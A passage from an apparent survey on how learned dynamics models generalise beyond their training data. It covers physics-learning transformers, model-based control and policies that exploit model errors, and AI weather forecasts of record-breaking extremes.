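*A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) reduced DynaMix step by step to a model with two adjustable parameters. The small model was still highly competitive on chaotic, periodic and real-world systems. Two parameters can hold little information about physical laws, so most of the model's performance must come from a fixed rule for reusing the recording it is given. The best settings for short-term prediction differed from those for reproducing long-term behaviour.

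### Planetary orbits

A model can predict the motion of familiar systems extremely well without using the law that produces that motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its R² was above 0.9999 on unseen solar systems from the same distribution.

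The researchers then tested whether the transformer had an inductive bias towards Newton's mechanics by training it further on a small amount of data to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Its predictions were poor. An automatic search for a formula that described them gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, one of which was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

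The comparison favours the second model, because a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the transformer could hardly infer that mass from recorded positions. But this disadvantage does not explain why three of the five formulas omitted the distance, which one can calculate from the positions.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed the failure partly to the form of the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the transformer a separate symbol for each. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals are no more closely related than those for distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion symbols, the best linear readout of the coordinates from the transformer's internal vectors had an R² of only about 0.86. A network must represent positions accurately to compute accurate distances.

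Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers directly on the coordinates of single planets, with some noise added to the past positions to make rollouts more stable. They also varied the number of past positions that the transformer could use. Newton's law needs only two. For a short time step Δ, a planet at position r(t) relative to the sun moves to approximately

r(t + Δ) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) − Δ²GM r(t)/|r(t)|³,

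where G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last adds the pull of the sun.

With two past positions, a linear readout could recover the force from the network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 past positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but a readout of the orbit's shape, such as the lengths of the ellipse's axes, reached 0.998. The transformer with the long history had apparently learned to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did. (A linear readout shows that the activity contains a quantity, although the network might not use it.)

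The transformers with a longer history also predicted familiar orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the history length by accuracy on such orbits would therefore favour a model that fits ellipses. If a second heavy body passes nearby, for example, the orbit is no longer an ellipse, whereas the rule based on forces needs only an additional force. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based model to extrapolate better but present this as speculation.

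### Video of moving objects

Video generators face the same problem and must also infer positions and speeds from pixels. In earlier work with PhyWorld, a simulator of simple moving objects, generators given unfamiliar motions tended to reproduce the closest training example. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, used the same simulator to test the Latent Dynamics Reasoning (LDR) model. They trained it on videos with limited ranges of starting conditions, then tested it on videos that followed the same laws of motion but started outside those ranges.

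The researchers trained a separate model for each task. The table compares LDR's errors in the ball's position with those of a standard video diffusion model.

| Task | Diffusion model, familiar conditions | Diffusion model, new conditions | LDR, familiar conditions | LDR, new conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant velocity | 0.081 | 0.705 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Flight under gravity | 0.076 | 0.459 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
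| Collision of two balls | 0.057 | 0.191 | 0.051 | 0.078 |
| Bouncing | 0.064 | 0.243 | 0.057 | 0.075 |
| Growing or shrinking ball | 0.067 | 0.246 | 0.040 | 0.046 |

On average, the diffusion model's error rose by 0.300 under new conditions, while LDR's rose by 0.013. The diffusion model had 26 times as many weights as LDR, so greater capacity does not explain LDR's advantage.

LDR first reduces each frame to a set of positions and sizes. It then calculates velocities and accelerations by subtraction across three frames. A network predicts only the change in acceleration, and fixed arithmetic turns this into the next position. For example, if an object is at 0, 1 and 4 in successive frames, its last two steps are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. If the network predicts no change in acceleration, the next step is 5 and the next position is 9.

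An object that moves at constant velocity or falls freely has a constant acceleration, so the correct output of the network is zero at every speed. The law of motion for these two tasks is already built into the arithmetic, which leaves the network almost nothing to extrapolate. Collisions and bounces are more informative because the acceleration changes abruptly, and the network has to learn when and by how much. After a collision, LDR's error was 0.063 under familiar conditions and 0.104 under new ones, compared with 0.070 and 0.333 for the diffusion model. Some of what LDR's network learned therefore also carried over to the new conditions.

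Both parts of the design reduced the average error under new conditions. It was 0.057 with the full design, 0.273 without the fixed arithmetic, and 0.151 with ordinary image features in place of positions and sizes. After training only on red balls moving from left to right, LDR also predicted the motion of a blue square moving from right to left. Li and colleagues limit their claims to simulated scenes with simple objects.

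### Equation solvers under new conditions

Many physical systems, such as flowing water or spreading heat, have a state that varies from point to point. Partial differential equations describe how this state changes, but solving them numerically can be slow. Researchers therefore train neural networks on computed solutions, then use the networks to predict solutions for other starting states or other values of the equations' constants.

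Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers*, tested their method, NOVA, on new starting states for equations that describe two chemicals reacting and spreading across a surface. In the training data, the starting concentrations were random noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution at each point. The test cases started from regular geometric patterns. These patterns are technically within the support of the training distribution, since a normal distribution can produce any values, but random noise will practically never resemble them.

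NOVA's typical error rose only from 0.0029 on random starting states to 0.0046 on the geometric patterns. The errors of two networks trained purely on data, a U-Net and a Fourier neural operator, increased by orders of magnitude. On random starting states, the Fourier neural operator's error was of the same order as NOVA's, so the in-distribution test did not reveal this difference.

NOVA does well on the new patterns because it uses the governing equation again when it makes a prediction. For each new case, it keeps the earlier layers of the network fixed and calculates the last-layer weights that best satisfy the equation, which requires no solutions for that case. The equation also holds for the geometric patterns, so it supplies the information that the training data lack. The method would not work for a system whose equation is unknown.

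The choice of architecture also matters. Wei and colleagues searched through 200 candidate architectures and chose the one that gave the best results after they adjusted its last layer. The architecture with the lowest training loss performed significantly worse after the same adjustment.

*PDE-JEPA* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested its model on new values of the equations' constants, such as the viscosity of a fluid. The table compares this model with Poseidon, a foundation model pretrained on the equations of fluid flow. The errors are relative to the size of the solution, so always predicting zero would score 1.

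| System | PDE-JEPA, familiar constants | PDE-JEPA, new constants | Poseidon, familiar constants | Poseidon, new constants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed one-dimensional equation | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.146 |
| Reacting chemicals | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| Waves in two dimensions | 0.114 | 0.157 | 0.421 | 1.511 |
| Swirling fluid | 0.035 | 0.288 | 0.068 | 0.665 |

Despite its pretraining, Poseidon had large errors under new constants, even for the swirling fluid, the system most like its pretraining data. For waves with new constants, it did worse than a model that always predicted zero.

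PDE-JEPA compresses the physical state into a vector q and learns how q changes over time. It receives the value of the constant, but the architecture restricts how the constant can affect the motion. With one constant ν, the rate of change is

dq/dt = C(q) + r(ν)D(q),

where C and D are learned functions and r(ν) is a rescaled version of the constant. This copies the form of many physical equations. In the equation for a swirling fluid, for instance, viscosity multiplies one term and appears nowhere else. An ordinary network could combine ν and q in any way that fits the training range. In PDE-JEPA, a new value of ν can only strengthen or weaken a response that the model has already learned.

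Tan and colleagues measured how much this restriction helps by adding it to an otherwise complete model. With new constants, it reduced the error from 0.321 to 0.157 for waves, but only from 0.397 to 0.288 for the swirling fluid, which was still about eight times the error with familiar constants. One possible reason is that a fluid with lower viscosity forms finer swirls, so a new constant also leads to new states q, and the formula does not restrict how C and D behave there.

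Researchers can also use physical knowledge to create more training data. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Dynamics through Physics-Guided Augmentation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compress observations and physical constants into a dictionary of typical states and interpolate between these to produce extra samples. They report that their method predicts better than existing ones under new physical conditions. Interpolation can fill gaps between known conditions, but it gives no direct evidence about behaviour missing from the dictionary, such as a second attractor.

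## Experiments in which a controller relies on a learned dynamics model

The systems in the previous section evolved on their own, so a bad prediction had no effect on which states came next. A controller uses predictions to choose actions, and those actions help determine the next states. In model predictive control, a planner simulates many action sequences with the dynamics model, carries out the first action of the best one, and plans again from the new state. Alternatively, engineers use rollouts from the model to train a policy, a function that gives an action for each state and is usually a second network. In both cases, each step earns a reward that measures how well the task is going, and the aim is to maximise the total reward, called the return.

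### How errors compound

Suppose that the model's one-step error is at most ε, and that the true system has Lipschitz constant K, meaning that two states a distance d apart lead to states at most Kd apart under the same action. If a rollout is off by e at some step, the next prediction is off by at most Ke + ε. The first part comes from starting in the wrong place and the second from the model's own error there. After H steps from a correct starting state, the error is therefore at most

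ε(1 + K + K² + … + K^(H−1)) = ε(K^H − 1)/(K − 1).

For ε = 0.01, K = 1.2 and H = 20, the sum is about 1.9, or nearly 190 times the one-step error. For K = 1 it is εH, or 0.2, and for K = 0.8 it never exceeds ε/(1 − K), or 0.05. When K is above 1, improving the model extends the usable horizon only slowly. At K = 1.2, a model with a tenth of the one-step error reaches the same bound only 12 or 13 steps later.

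The one-step error has to stay below ε at every state in the rollout, including predicted states that the real system never reaches. If the rollout leaves the sampled region after ten steps and ε rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the bound after 20 steps is 4.2.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how errors grow in a simulated system with three variables. The next value of each variable is ρ times its current value, plus random multiples of other variables, an action and some noise. Disturbances eventually die out if ρ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The networks learned from 100 trajectories and predicted another 100. Their errors grew quickly when ρ was close to 1, but in clearly stable systems they levelled off after a short horizon.

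The formula does not reflect this levelling off because K measures the largest possible growth in a single step. With ρ = 0.5 and the multiples that link the variables set to 1, the largest value in the experiment, an error can become 2.5 times as large in one step. For ε = 0.01, the formula then gives a bound of about 600,000 after 20 steps, but the actual error can never exceed 0.18 because errors pass from one variable to the next and then fade.

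Noise raised the overall error but did not make rollouts diverge faster. Increasing the number of variables from 3 to 81 had little effect as long as the links between them stayed equally strong. Random actions mattered more, because their effect on the state changed from one trajectory to the next and no model could learn it. Removing this effect reduced the error about a hundredfold. Network depth, network width and training set size made little difference in this simple system. On simulated robots, the ranking of model types varied by robot.

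The levelling off is of limited practical use because, as Lambert and colleagues note, it usually happens when the predictions are already too poor for control.

### Policies that exploit the model

Errors compound whichever actions are taken, but a controller also selects actions by their predicted return, which favours overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true return of 0. The model's errors in predicted return are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the 990 plans that stay in the sampled region and 1 for the ten that leave it. One of those ten will have the highest predicted return about 99% of the time, and the model will overestimate its return by about 1.5 on average.

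*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) reports that policies exploited regions where the learned model had little data, an effect called model exploitation. The paper observed this in a standard method that repeatedly runs the policy on a simulated robot to collect data, fits a network to all the data so far, and improves the policy on rollouts from that network. When the method trained a swimming robot with a single model, the predicted return rose during policy training while the real return fell.

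Regularisation and cross-validation are not enough to keep a learned dynamics model accurate during policy training. They help the model predict well on states from the same distribution as its training data, but policy training leads the policy towards states where data are scarce.

Kurutach and colleagues' remedy, ME-TRPO, trains several networks on the same data, each with different initial weights and sample order. At each step of a rollout, a randomly chosen network predicts the next state, so a policy cannot rely on one network's mistake for the whole rollout. Policy training stops soon after the share of networks that predict an improvement falls below 70%.

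On six simulated robots, from a swimmer to a humanoid, ME-TRPO matched leading model-free methods, which learn by trial and error without a dynamics model, using about a hundredth of the data. The ensemble only partly explains this result, because ME-TRPO also replaced the older method's policy update, which used gradients calculated through the model even though the model was not trained to make those gradients accurate. With the new update in place, performance still improved as the ensemble grew from one network to 5, 10 and 20, most noticeably on harder tasks such as a four-legged robot.

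When Kurutach and colleagues used the mean or median of the ensemble's predictions in rollouts, instead of choosing one at random, the policy for a running robot got worse in later rounds. A likely reason is that averaging hides the disagreement between the networks. With random choice, the simulated state jumps about wherever the networks disagree, so a plan that depends on one precise outcome there will often fail in simulation too.

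They also tried stopping policy training according to the real return, but this did worse than using the ensemble's estimate because it was too cautious and left the policy little room to explore. An exploited error is useful if the policy then runs on the real system, because the run supplies samples from the region where the model was wrong and the next model can correct the error. Repeating this process keeps extending the support of the training data, though it involves some failures along the way.

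### Exploitation with a fixed data set

That correction is missing when the data set is fixed. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) recorded 500 episodes for each of five simulated tasks, at five stages of another agent's training, so the data ranged from random to expert movements. They then used ensembles of five networks for model predictive control.

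The planner earned almost as much reward as it did with the true simulator on four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, catching a ball in a cup, and walking. Every model failed on the fifth task, which involved a humanoid. The planner found action sequences that made the humanoid float in mid-air, but only in the model.

In the cup task, the planner often tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The networks predicted the collision in ordinary rollouts and missed it only for action sequences that the planner's search found, so checking ordinary rollouts would not have revealed the problem. Because the planner ranked plans by their average reward across the five networks, either several networks shared the error or one network overestimated the reward by enough to raise the average.

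For networks that output a single prediction, using an ensemble doubled the reward in the cup task and raised it by up to 20% in the other tasks. Increasing the ensemble beyond five networks added little.

Lutter and colleagues also found that squared error is a poor guide to how useful a model is for planning. Training the networks to predict several steps ahead raised the reward, and three to five steps worked best. With longer horizons, the squared error on test trajectories kept falling, but in two of the tasks the reward also fell. In the cup task, only models with a coarse time step earned a high reward, although their squared error was about ten times that of models with finer steps. The ball's path after a collision hardly matters in this task, as long as the ball cannot pass through the cup.

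A rollout can leave the sampled region even when the robot does nothing unusual. Simulators often describe an angle by its sine and cosine, whose squares add to 1 in every recorded state. Small prediction errors soon change this sum to 0.97 or 1.04, for example. No real state has such a sum, so the model has no data there and makes arbitrary predictions, which a planner can exploit. A common remedy is to add noise to the training inputs so that the network learns to return to valid states. Networks that predict a probability distribution could not solve the cup task without this noise, but too much noise lowered the reward.

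### Short rollouts and penalties for disagreement

Engineers can also limit how far a rollout strays from the data. If each rollout starts from a recorded state and runs for five steps instead of 20, the bound for ε = 0.01 and K = 1.2 falls from 1.9 to 0.07. According to Lambert and colleagues, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO) uses short horizons for this reason, but doing so loses much of the benefit of a model that can look ahead. Short rollouts also give little protection if the first action is unlike any in the data.

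Another approach makes uncertain regions unattractive. As Lutter and colleagues describe, two methods for fixed data sets, MOPO and MOReL, penalise the reward in states where the model is very uncertain. In its simplest form, the penalised reward for taking action a in state s is

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where r is the ordinary reward, u is a measure of disagreement, such as the largest distance between any two networks' predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a plan in the sampled region has a predicted return of 10 and a total disagreement of 0.1, while a plan outside it has a predicted return of 14 and a disagreement of 3. With λ = 2, their scores are 9.8 and 8, so the planner stays with the data. If the networks disagreed by only 0.5 about the second plan, its score would be 13 and the planner would choose it.

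Networks can agree on a wrong prediction. Suppose five ReLU networks learn the force on a pendulum from swings of up to 0.5 radians. Networks of this type tend to continue in a straight line beyond their data. All five have fitted the same curve up to the edge of the data, so their slopes beyond it might lie between 0.85 and 0.91 (values invented for illustration). At 2.5 radians, they would then predict forces between 2.18 and 2.30, when the true value is 0.60. Their predictions differ by at most 0.12, but each is wrong by at least 1.58, about 13 times as much. A λ large enough to allow for this error would also rule out many plans that the model predicts well.

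Disagreement between networks reveals only the errors they don't share, and networks with the same architecture and data tend to share some. One response is to build the ensemble differently. Hoang and Ngo (2020), in *Bayes-Adaptive Deep Model-Based Policy Optimisation*, argue that ME-TRPO represents uncertainty poorly because it weights every network equally and never updates the weights. Their method draws networks approximately in proportion to their probability given the data. It also trains a policy that can use past states and actions to adapt to whichever network is generating the rollout. They report that their method learns better policies than ME-TRPO from less data.

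Even with better sampling, an ensemble lacks evidence from unobserved regions, so it will show the right amount of uncertainty there only if its built-in assumptions suit the system.

### Accuracy where the task needs it

Limited capacity can also cause control failures. A network too small to be accurate everywhere may have its largest errors where the task is most sensitive. For example, complicated air forces act on a quadrotor close to the ground. These forces matter a great deal for a precise landing but appear in only a small part of most flight data.

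Zhang, Paternain and Ribeiro (2021), in *Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning*, add a constraint to the training of the dynamics model. Training still minimises the average error over all the data, but the error on a chosen set of states, such as those near the ground, must also stay below a limit. The algorithm enforces the limit by giving those states extra weight, which it adjusts during training. They prove that the loss from solving this problem approximately, with a network and a finite sample, becomes arbitrarily small when the network class is rich enough and the sample is large enough.

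This moves accuracy from one sampled region to another. Like reweighting for covariate shift, it cannot compensate for a lack of samples in a region. If no sample lies near the ground, the measured error there is zero, so every network satisfies the constraint.

### Controllers that leave the sampled region

So far, the errors have mostly concerned simulated rollouts. The real system can also move out of the sampled region, and the controller's own actions may be what drives it out. Ahmed, del Rio-Chanona and Mercangöz (2022), in *Learning Linear Representations of Nonlinear Dynamics Using Deep Learning*, demonstrate this with a system small enough to solve exactly. Its two variables change at the rates

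dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁ and dx₂/dt = x₂ − x₁² + u,

where u is the control input. The aim is to bring both variables to zero. Without control, x₁ shrinks by itself but x₂ can grow without limit.

Engineers have well-developed methods for controlling linear systems, so the textbook approach approximates the equations near zero by linear ones, which here means leaving out x₁². Treating x₁² as a third variable makes all three equations linear without approximation, because its rate of change is −0.2x₁². Ahmed and colleagues trained a network to find a suitable third variable from data.

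With a broad training set, the controller brought the system from (5, 5) to zero as well as the exact solution did, and much faster than the textbook approximation. With a narrower set, the model appeared to fit its training trajectories just as well, but the controller failed to bring x₂ to zero and did worse than the textbook approximation. The system had started inside the sampled region, but the controller steered it outside, where the model it relied on was no longer valid.

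Ahmed and colleagues note that even the successful model has coefficients very different from the exact ones, and link this to the model being valid only within its data. But most of the difference comes from the choice of third variable. The learned coefficients are close to those of an equally exact linear system that uses (x₁² − 5.5x₁)/12.8 instead of x₁². Errors outside the data are therefore more likely to come from the network that computes the third variable than from the linear equations.

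Sampling the whole region of interest solves the problem for two or three variables, but the curse of dimensionality soon makes a full grid impractical. For the simulated robot discussed earlier, with 17 state variables and 6 actions, a grid with ten values of each would need 10²³ samples. Ahmed and colleagues point out that many of these combinations are physically impossible, so a sampling plan that leaves them out could be much smaller.

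### Copying a predictive controller

Model predictive control is often too slow to run in real time, so engineers sometimes train a network to imitate it. Kumar (2022), in *Modelling Controllers for Cyber Physical Systems Using Neural Networks*, did this for a simulated bicycle-like robot with four state variables and two controls. The network had two hidden layers of 512 units and learned from 400,000 data points, taken from 1,600 simulations with the original controller.

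The network followed the original controller almost perfectly from starting states within the bounds of the training data, but performed poorly from starting states outside them. Kumar then doubled the data to 800,000 points, with all the extra points coming from the same region as before. This made the imitation inside the bounds practically exact, but outside them the trajectories now diverged wildly.

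Kumar then added random noise to the states in the data set to spread the samples over a wider area. The network kept oscillating around the target, even with 1.4 million noisy data points. Wider coverage is of little use unless the original controller recalculates its action for each altered state, because otherwise the network learns actions that belong to slightly different states.

The method that worked was DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the network drives the robot, the original controller calculates the action it would have taken in each state visited, and these state-action pairs are added to the training data. Kumar began with 40,000 training points and added 8,000 in each of ten rounds, for a total of 120,000, less than a tenth of the largest noisy data set. By the end, the network also performed well from starting states outside the bounds.

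The typical error in the actions was 0.32 at the start, rose to 0.43 after two rounds as the network entered unfamiliar states, and fell to 0.23 by the tenth round. The result comes from a single simulated robot, but it fits the explanation that where the samples were taken mattered more than how many there were. DAgger needs the original controller to be available throughout training, and the network's early mistakes have to be tolerable.

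### A guarantee for learned controllers in a loop

Theoretical work has begun to analyse the learned function and the control loop together. *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (Fabiani, 2026) starts from algorithmic stability. If replacing any one of the N training samples hardly changes the result, the result cannot depend much on which samples happened to be drawn, so the average training loss should be close to the expected loss.

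In a loop, replacing a sample slightly changes the controller's output at every step, and each change also affects later states. If this changes the state by at most ζ per step, and the loop multiplies any existing difference between two states by q < 1 at each step, the total difference never exceeds ζ/(1 − q). This is the same geometric sum as for compounding errors, with q in place of K. If q is 1, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, and if q is above 1, the loop may amplify the change.

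Fabiani replaces 1/(1 − q) by a more general gain, which a standard optimisation program can compute. It also covers loops that are stable but let some differences grow at first, as in the three-variable system with ρ = 0.5. Let η be the most that the final loss can change when one sample is replaced, and M the largest possible loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss then exceeds the average training loss by at most

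η + (Nη + M)√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

For several common learning methods, ζ is proportional to 1/N, so this limit goes to zero as the sample grows.

The loop can determine whether the guarantee is useful, even when the learned function's sensitivity to its data stays the same. With N = 10,000, M = 1, δ = 0.05, ζ = 2/N and a loss that changes no faster than the state, the limit on the gap is 0.27 for q = 0.8. For q = 0.98, the limit is about 2.5, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

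Fabiani checked the argument on a small simulated system, using a controller learned by kernel regression rather than a neural network. As the number of training samples N grew from 25 to 1,000, the effect of a single sample on the controller shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, and so did its effect on the system's state after 40 steps.

Like the VC bounds, this guarantee holds only for the distribution that supplied the samples. A controller that outputs zero whatever its data has ζ = 0 and easily satisfies the bound, however badly it performs. Fabiani also stresses that a small training error is not enough in a closed loop, because the loop generates the controller's inputs, which may differ from the training samples.

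### Coverage of actions in robot models

A data set can cover the relevant states but lack most of the actions possible in them. Demonstrations typically have this gap because they show what a skilled operator did in each situation, but not what would have happened otherwise. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2026) measured the effect of filling this gap in the training data of a world-action model, a robot controller that predicts future video together with the robot's actions.

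One component is an inverse dynamics model, which takes the current camera image and a video of the intended next moments and outputs the actions that would produce them. To widen its training data, the researchers reset a simulator to states from the demonstrations and ran other action sequences from there, whether or not these completed the task.

They then tested the model on four tasks outside its training set. For each, they tuned a video predictor to the task but left the inverse model unchanged. The table compares inverse models that received only the current situation and the intended video ("local context") with models that also received the language instruction and the history ("full context").

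| Inverse model | Training data | Success, familiar tasks | Success, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full context | Demonstrations | 97.8% | 44.5% |
| Full context | Demonstrations and alternative actions | 92.2% | 47.0% |
| Local context | Demonstrations | 25.8% | 21.5% |
| Local context | Alternative actions | 90.6% | 84.5% |
| Local context | Demonstrations and alternative actions | 94.4% | 84.0% |

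Adding alternative actions to the training data raised the local-context model's success on the new tasks from 21.5% to 84.0%, but hardly helped the full-context model. A plausible explanation is that the full-context model, which sees the instruction and history, can do well on familiar tasks by recognising the task and repeating the demonstrated actions, without learning how each movement changes the image. The local-context model cannot use this shortcut, so it would benefit more from better coverage.

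The effect was also large for a forward dynamics model, which predicts the video that will follow from given actions. The researchers ran 16 different action sequences from the same starting state and checked whether each predicted video was closer to its own real outcome than to the other 15. Guessing would succeed 6% of the time. A model trained on demonstrations alone succeeded 21.1% of the time, and one trained on alternative actions succeeded 71.3% of the time.

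All of these comparisons took place in simulation, where an experimenter can return to exactly the same state any number of times. Yu and colleagues expect physical robots to require methods that need less data.

Current systems are very reliable on tasks for which they have demonstrations. The best version of OpenWAM succeeds in 98.6% of attempts on average across four groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. With two real robot arms, it succeeds in about 92% of attempts at toasting bread, finishing a small Rubik's cube and sorting cups by colour. But on four new tasks, the version trained on LIBERO's long tasks succeeded in an average of 10.5% of attempts without further training. It succeeded in 42% of attempts at stacking bowls and placing them in a tray, and in none at the other three tasks. After training on the new tasks, the average rose to 93.0%.

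## Evidence from field data: weather, medicine and robots

In a simulator, researchers choose which region to leave without samples. Records of real weather, patients and robots already have gaps, and often nobody knows exactly where they are. Researchers can still withhold part of a record, which can isolate the effect of missing data. They can also compare a model's errors on familiar and unfamiliar cases, but this alone can't isolate that effect because the unfamiliar cases may also be harder.

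### Removing storms from the weather record

An AI weather model is a dynamics model of the whole atmosphere. Each step covers a few hours, and a rollout gives a forecast for several days. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physical model.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained the FourCastNet model on altered versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. They measured a cyclone's strength by its central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. In one version, they deleted every global snapshot with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones.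 They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

| Training data | Forecasts of the strongest storms |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Strong cyclones removed worldwide | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
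| Strong cyclones removed from one ocean basin | Storms in that basin intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the networks trained with strong cyclones fell below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the networks trained without them stayed above 980 hPa for five days, which would have suggested a moderate Category 3 storm. When a forecast began with a storm whose pressure was already below 988 hPa, these networks predicted that it would weaken towards the intensities in their training data.

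The failure must be due to the absence of strong tropical cyclones from the training data. The amount of data does not explain it, because deleting a random quarter did no harm. Network capacity does not explain it either, because the same architecture forecast the storms fairly well when its training data included strong ones. Routine tests would not have revealed the problem, because all versions had similar average scores for global weather, and forecasts of the storms' tracks were also similar when strong cyclones were missing worldwide.

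These networks' training data still contained winter storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but those storms have a different source of energy and a different relation between wind and pressure. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean were more useful. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, networks trained without strong cyclones from that basin did about as well as those trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues suggest that the remaining shortfall may come from training on fewer intense storms. They tested only one model and one type of extreme weather. They expect others to behave similarly but have not shown this.

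A second experiment suggests that weather models can learn about a storm in one place from similar storms elsewhere. In April 2024, 60 millimetres of rain fell on the Dubai area in 12 hours, almost twice the local maximum of 33 millimetres in the training data. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested whether GraphCast had extrapolated from weaker local storms or learned from equally heavy storms in other regions. They capped the rainfall of similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimetres, then trained GraphCast further on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure.

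This shows that the original forecast depended on distant storms. But capping the rainfall also trains the network to predict no more than 30 millimetres from such storms, so a network trained without those storms might behave differently. Either way, an event can be unprecedented in one place and still lie in a region of input space that the global training data cover.

GraphCast also underestimated storms that had a precedent in its training data. It predicted 30 to 60 millimetres for five storms that brought more than 90 millimetres in 12 hours, even though the training data included a similar storm with 126 millimetres. Such storms are rare, but smoothing also contributes to the underestimates. FuXi, another AI model, predicted about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead and 44 millimetres one day ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the five-day shortfall to the loss of small-scale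 detail in longer forecasts, not to missing data.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Removing data and retraining takes a lot of computation, so most studies instead test existing models on unusual weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on cases where the weather at a point on land broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month. The study found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind in 2020.

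The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over the whole year, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking weather at almost every forecast range. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

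However, training on squared error makes a model predict the average outcome, and even a perfect forecast of that average would show some of this pattern. Suppose the possible temperatures on a certain type of afternoon are normally distributed around 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 41 °C. On the 7% of afternoons that break the record, the temperature averages 41.9 °C, so the best forecast of the average, 38 °C, is 3.9 °C too low. The forecast is on average 4.7 °C too low on afternoons that break the record by at least 1 °C, and 5.6 °C too low on those that break it by at least 2 °C. The error therefore grows with the margin without any failure of extrapolation.

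Because selecting cases by their outcome can bias a comparison, Zhang and colleagues also selected cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, and HRES still had smaller errors. But the result for temperature depends on which estimate of the actual weather the forecasts are compared with. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, using forecasts made two days ahead. On heat and cold records, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but larger errors against the analysis from which HRES starts its forecasts. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both.

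The choice of score matters too. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted misses and false alarms for 2022. The first author of the original comparison is also an author of this paper. The table gives its results for record heat, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast for each one observed |
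| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES generally does best on a score that covers only the observed records, but this score ignores false alarms. The AI models do considerably better at longer ranges on a score that includes false alarms, though it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. When Biegert and colleagues separated the information in the forecasts from their calibration, they found that all the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that, after recalibration, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative models in most settings, including at record thresholds.

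Newer AI models avoid the problem of forecasting an average by producing many alternative forecasts for the same moment. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on the heat of 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures were higher than all 50 of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, depending on how far ahead they were made, while only 9% to 17% were higher than all the forecasts from the AI model WeatherNext 2. The gap was smaller against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where 62% to 63% of records were above all the physics-based forecasts and 50% to 52% were above all the AI forecasts.

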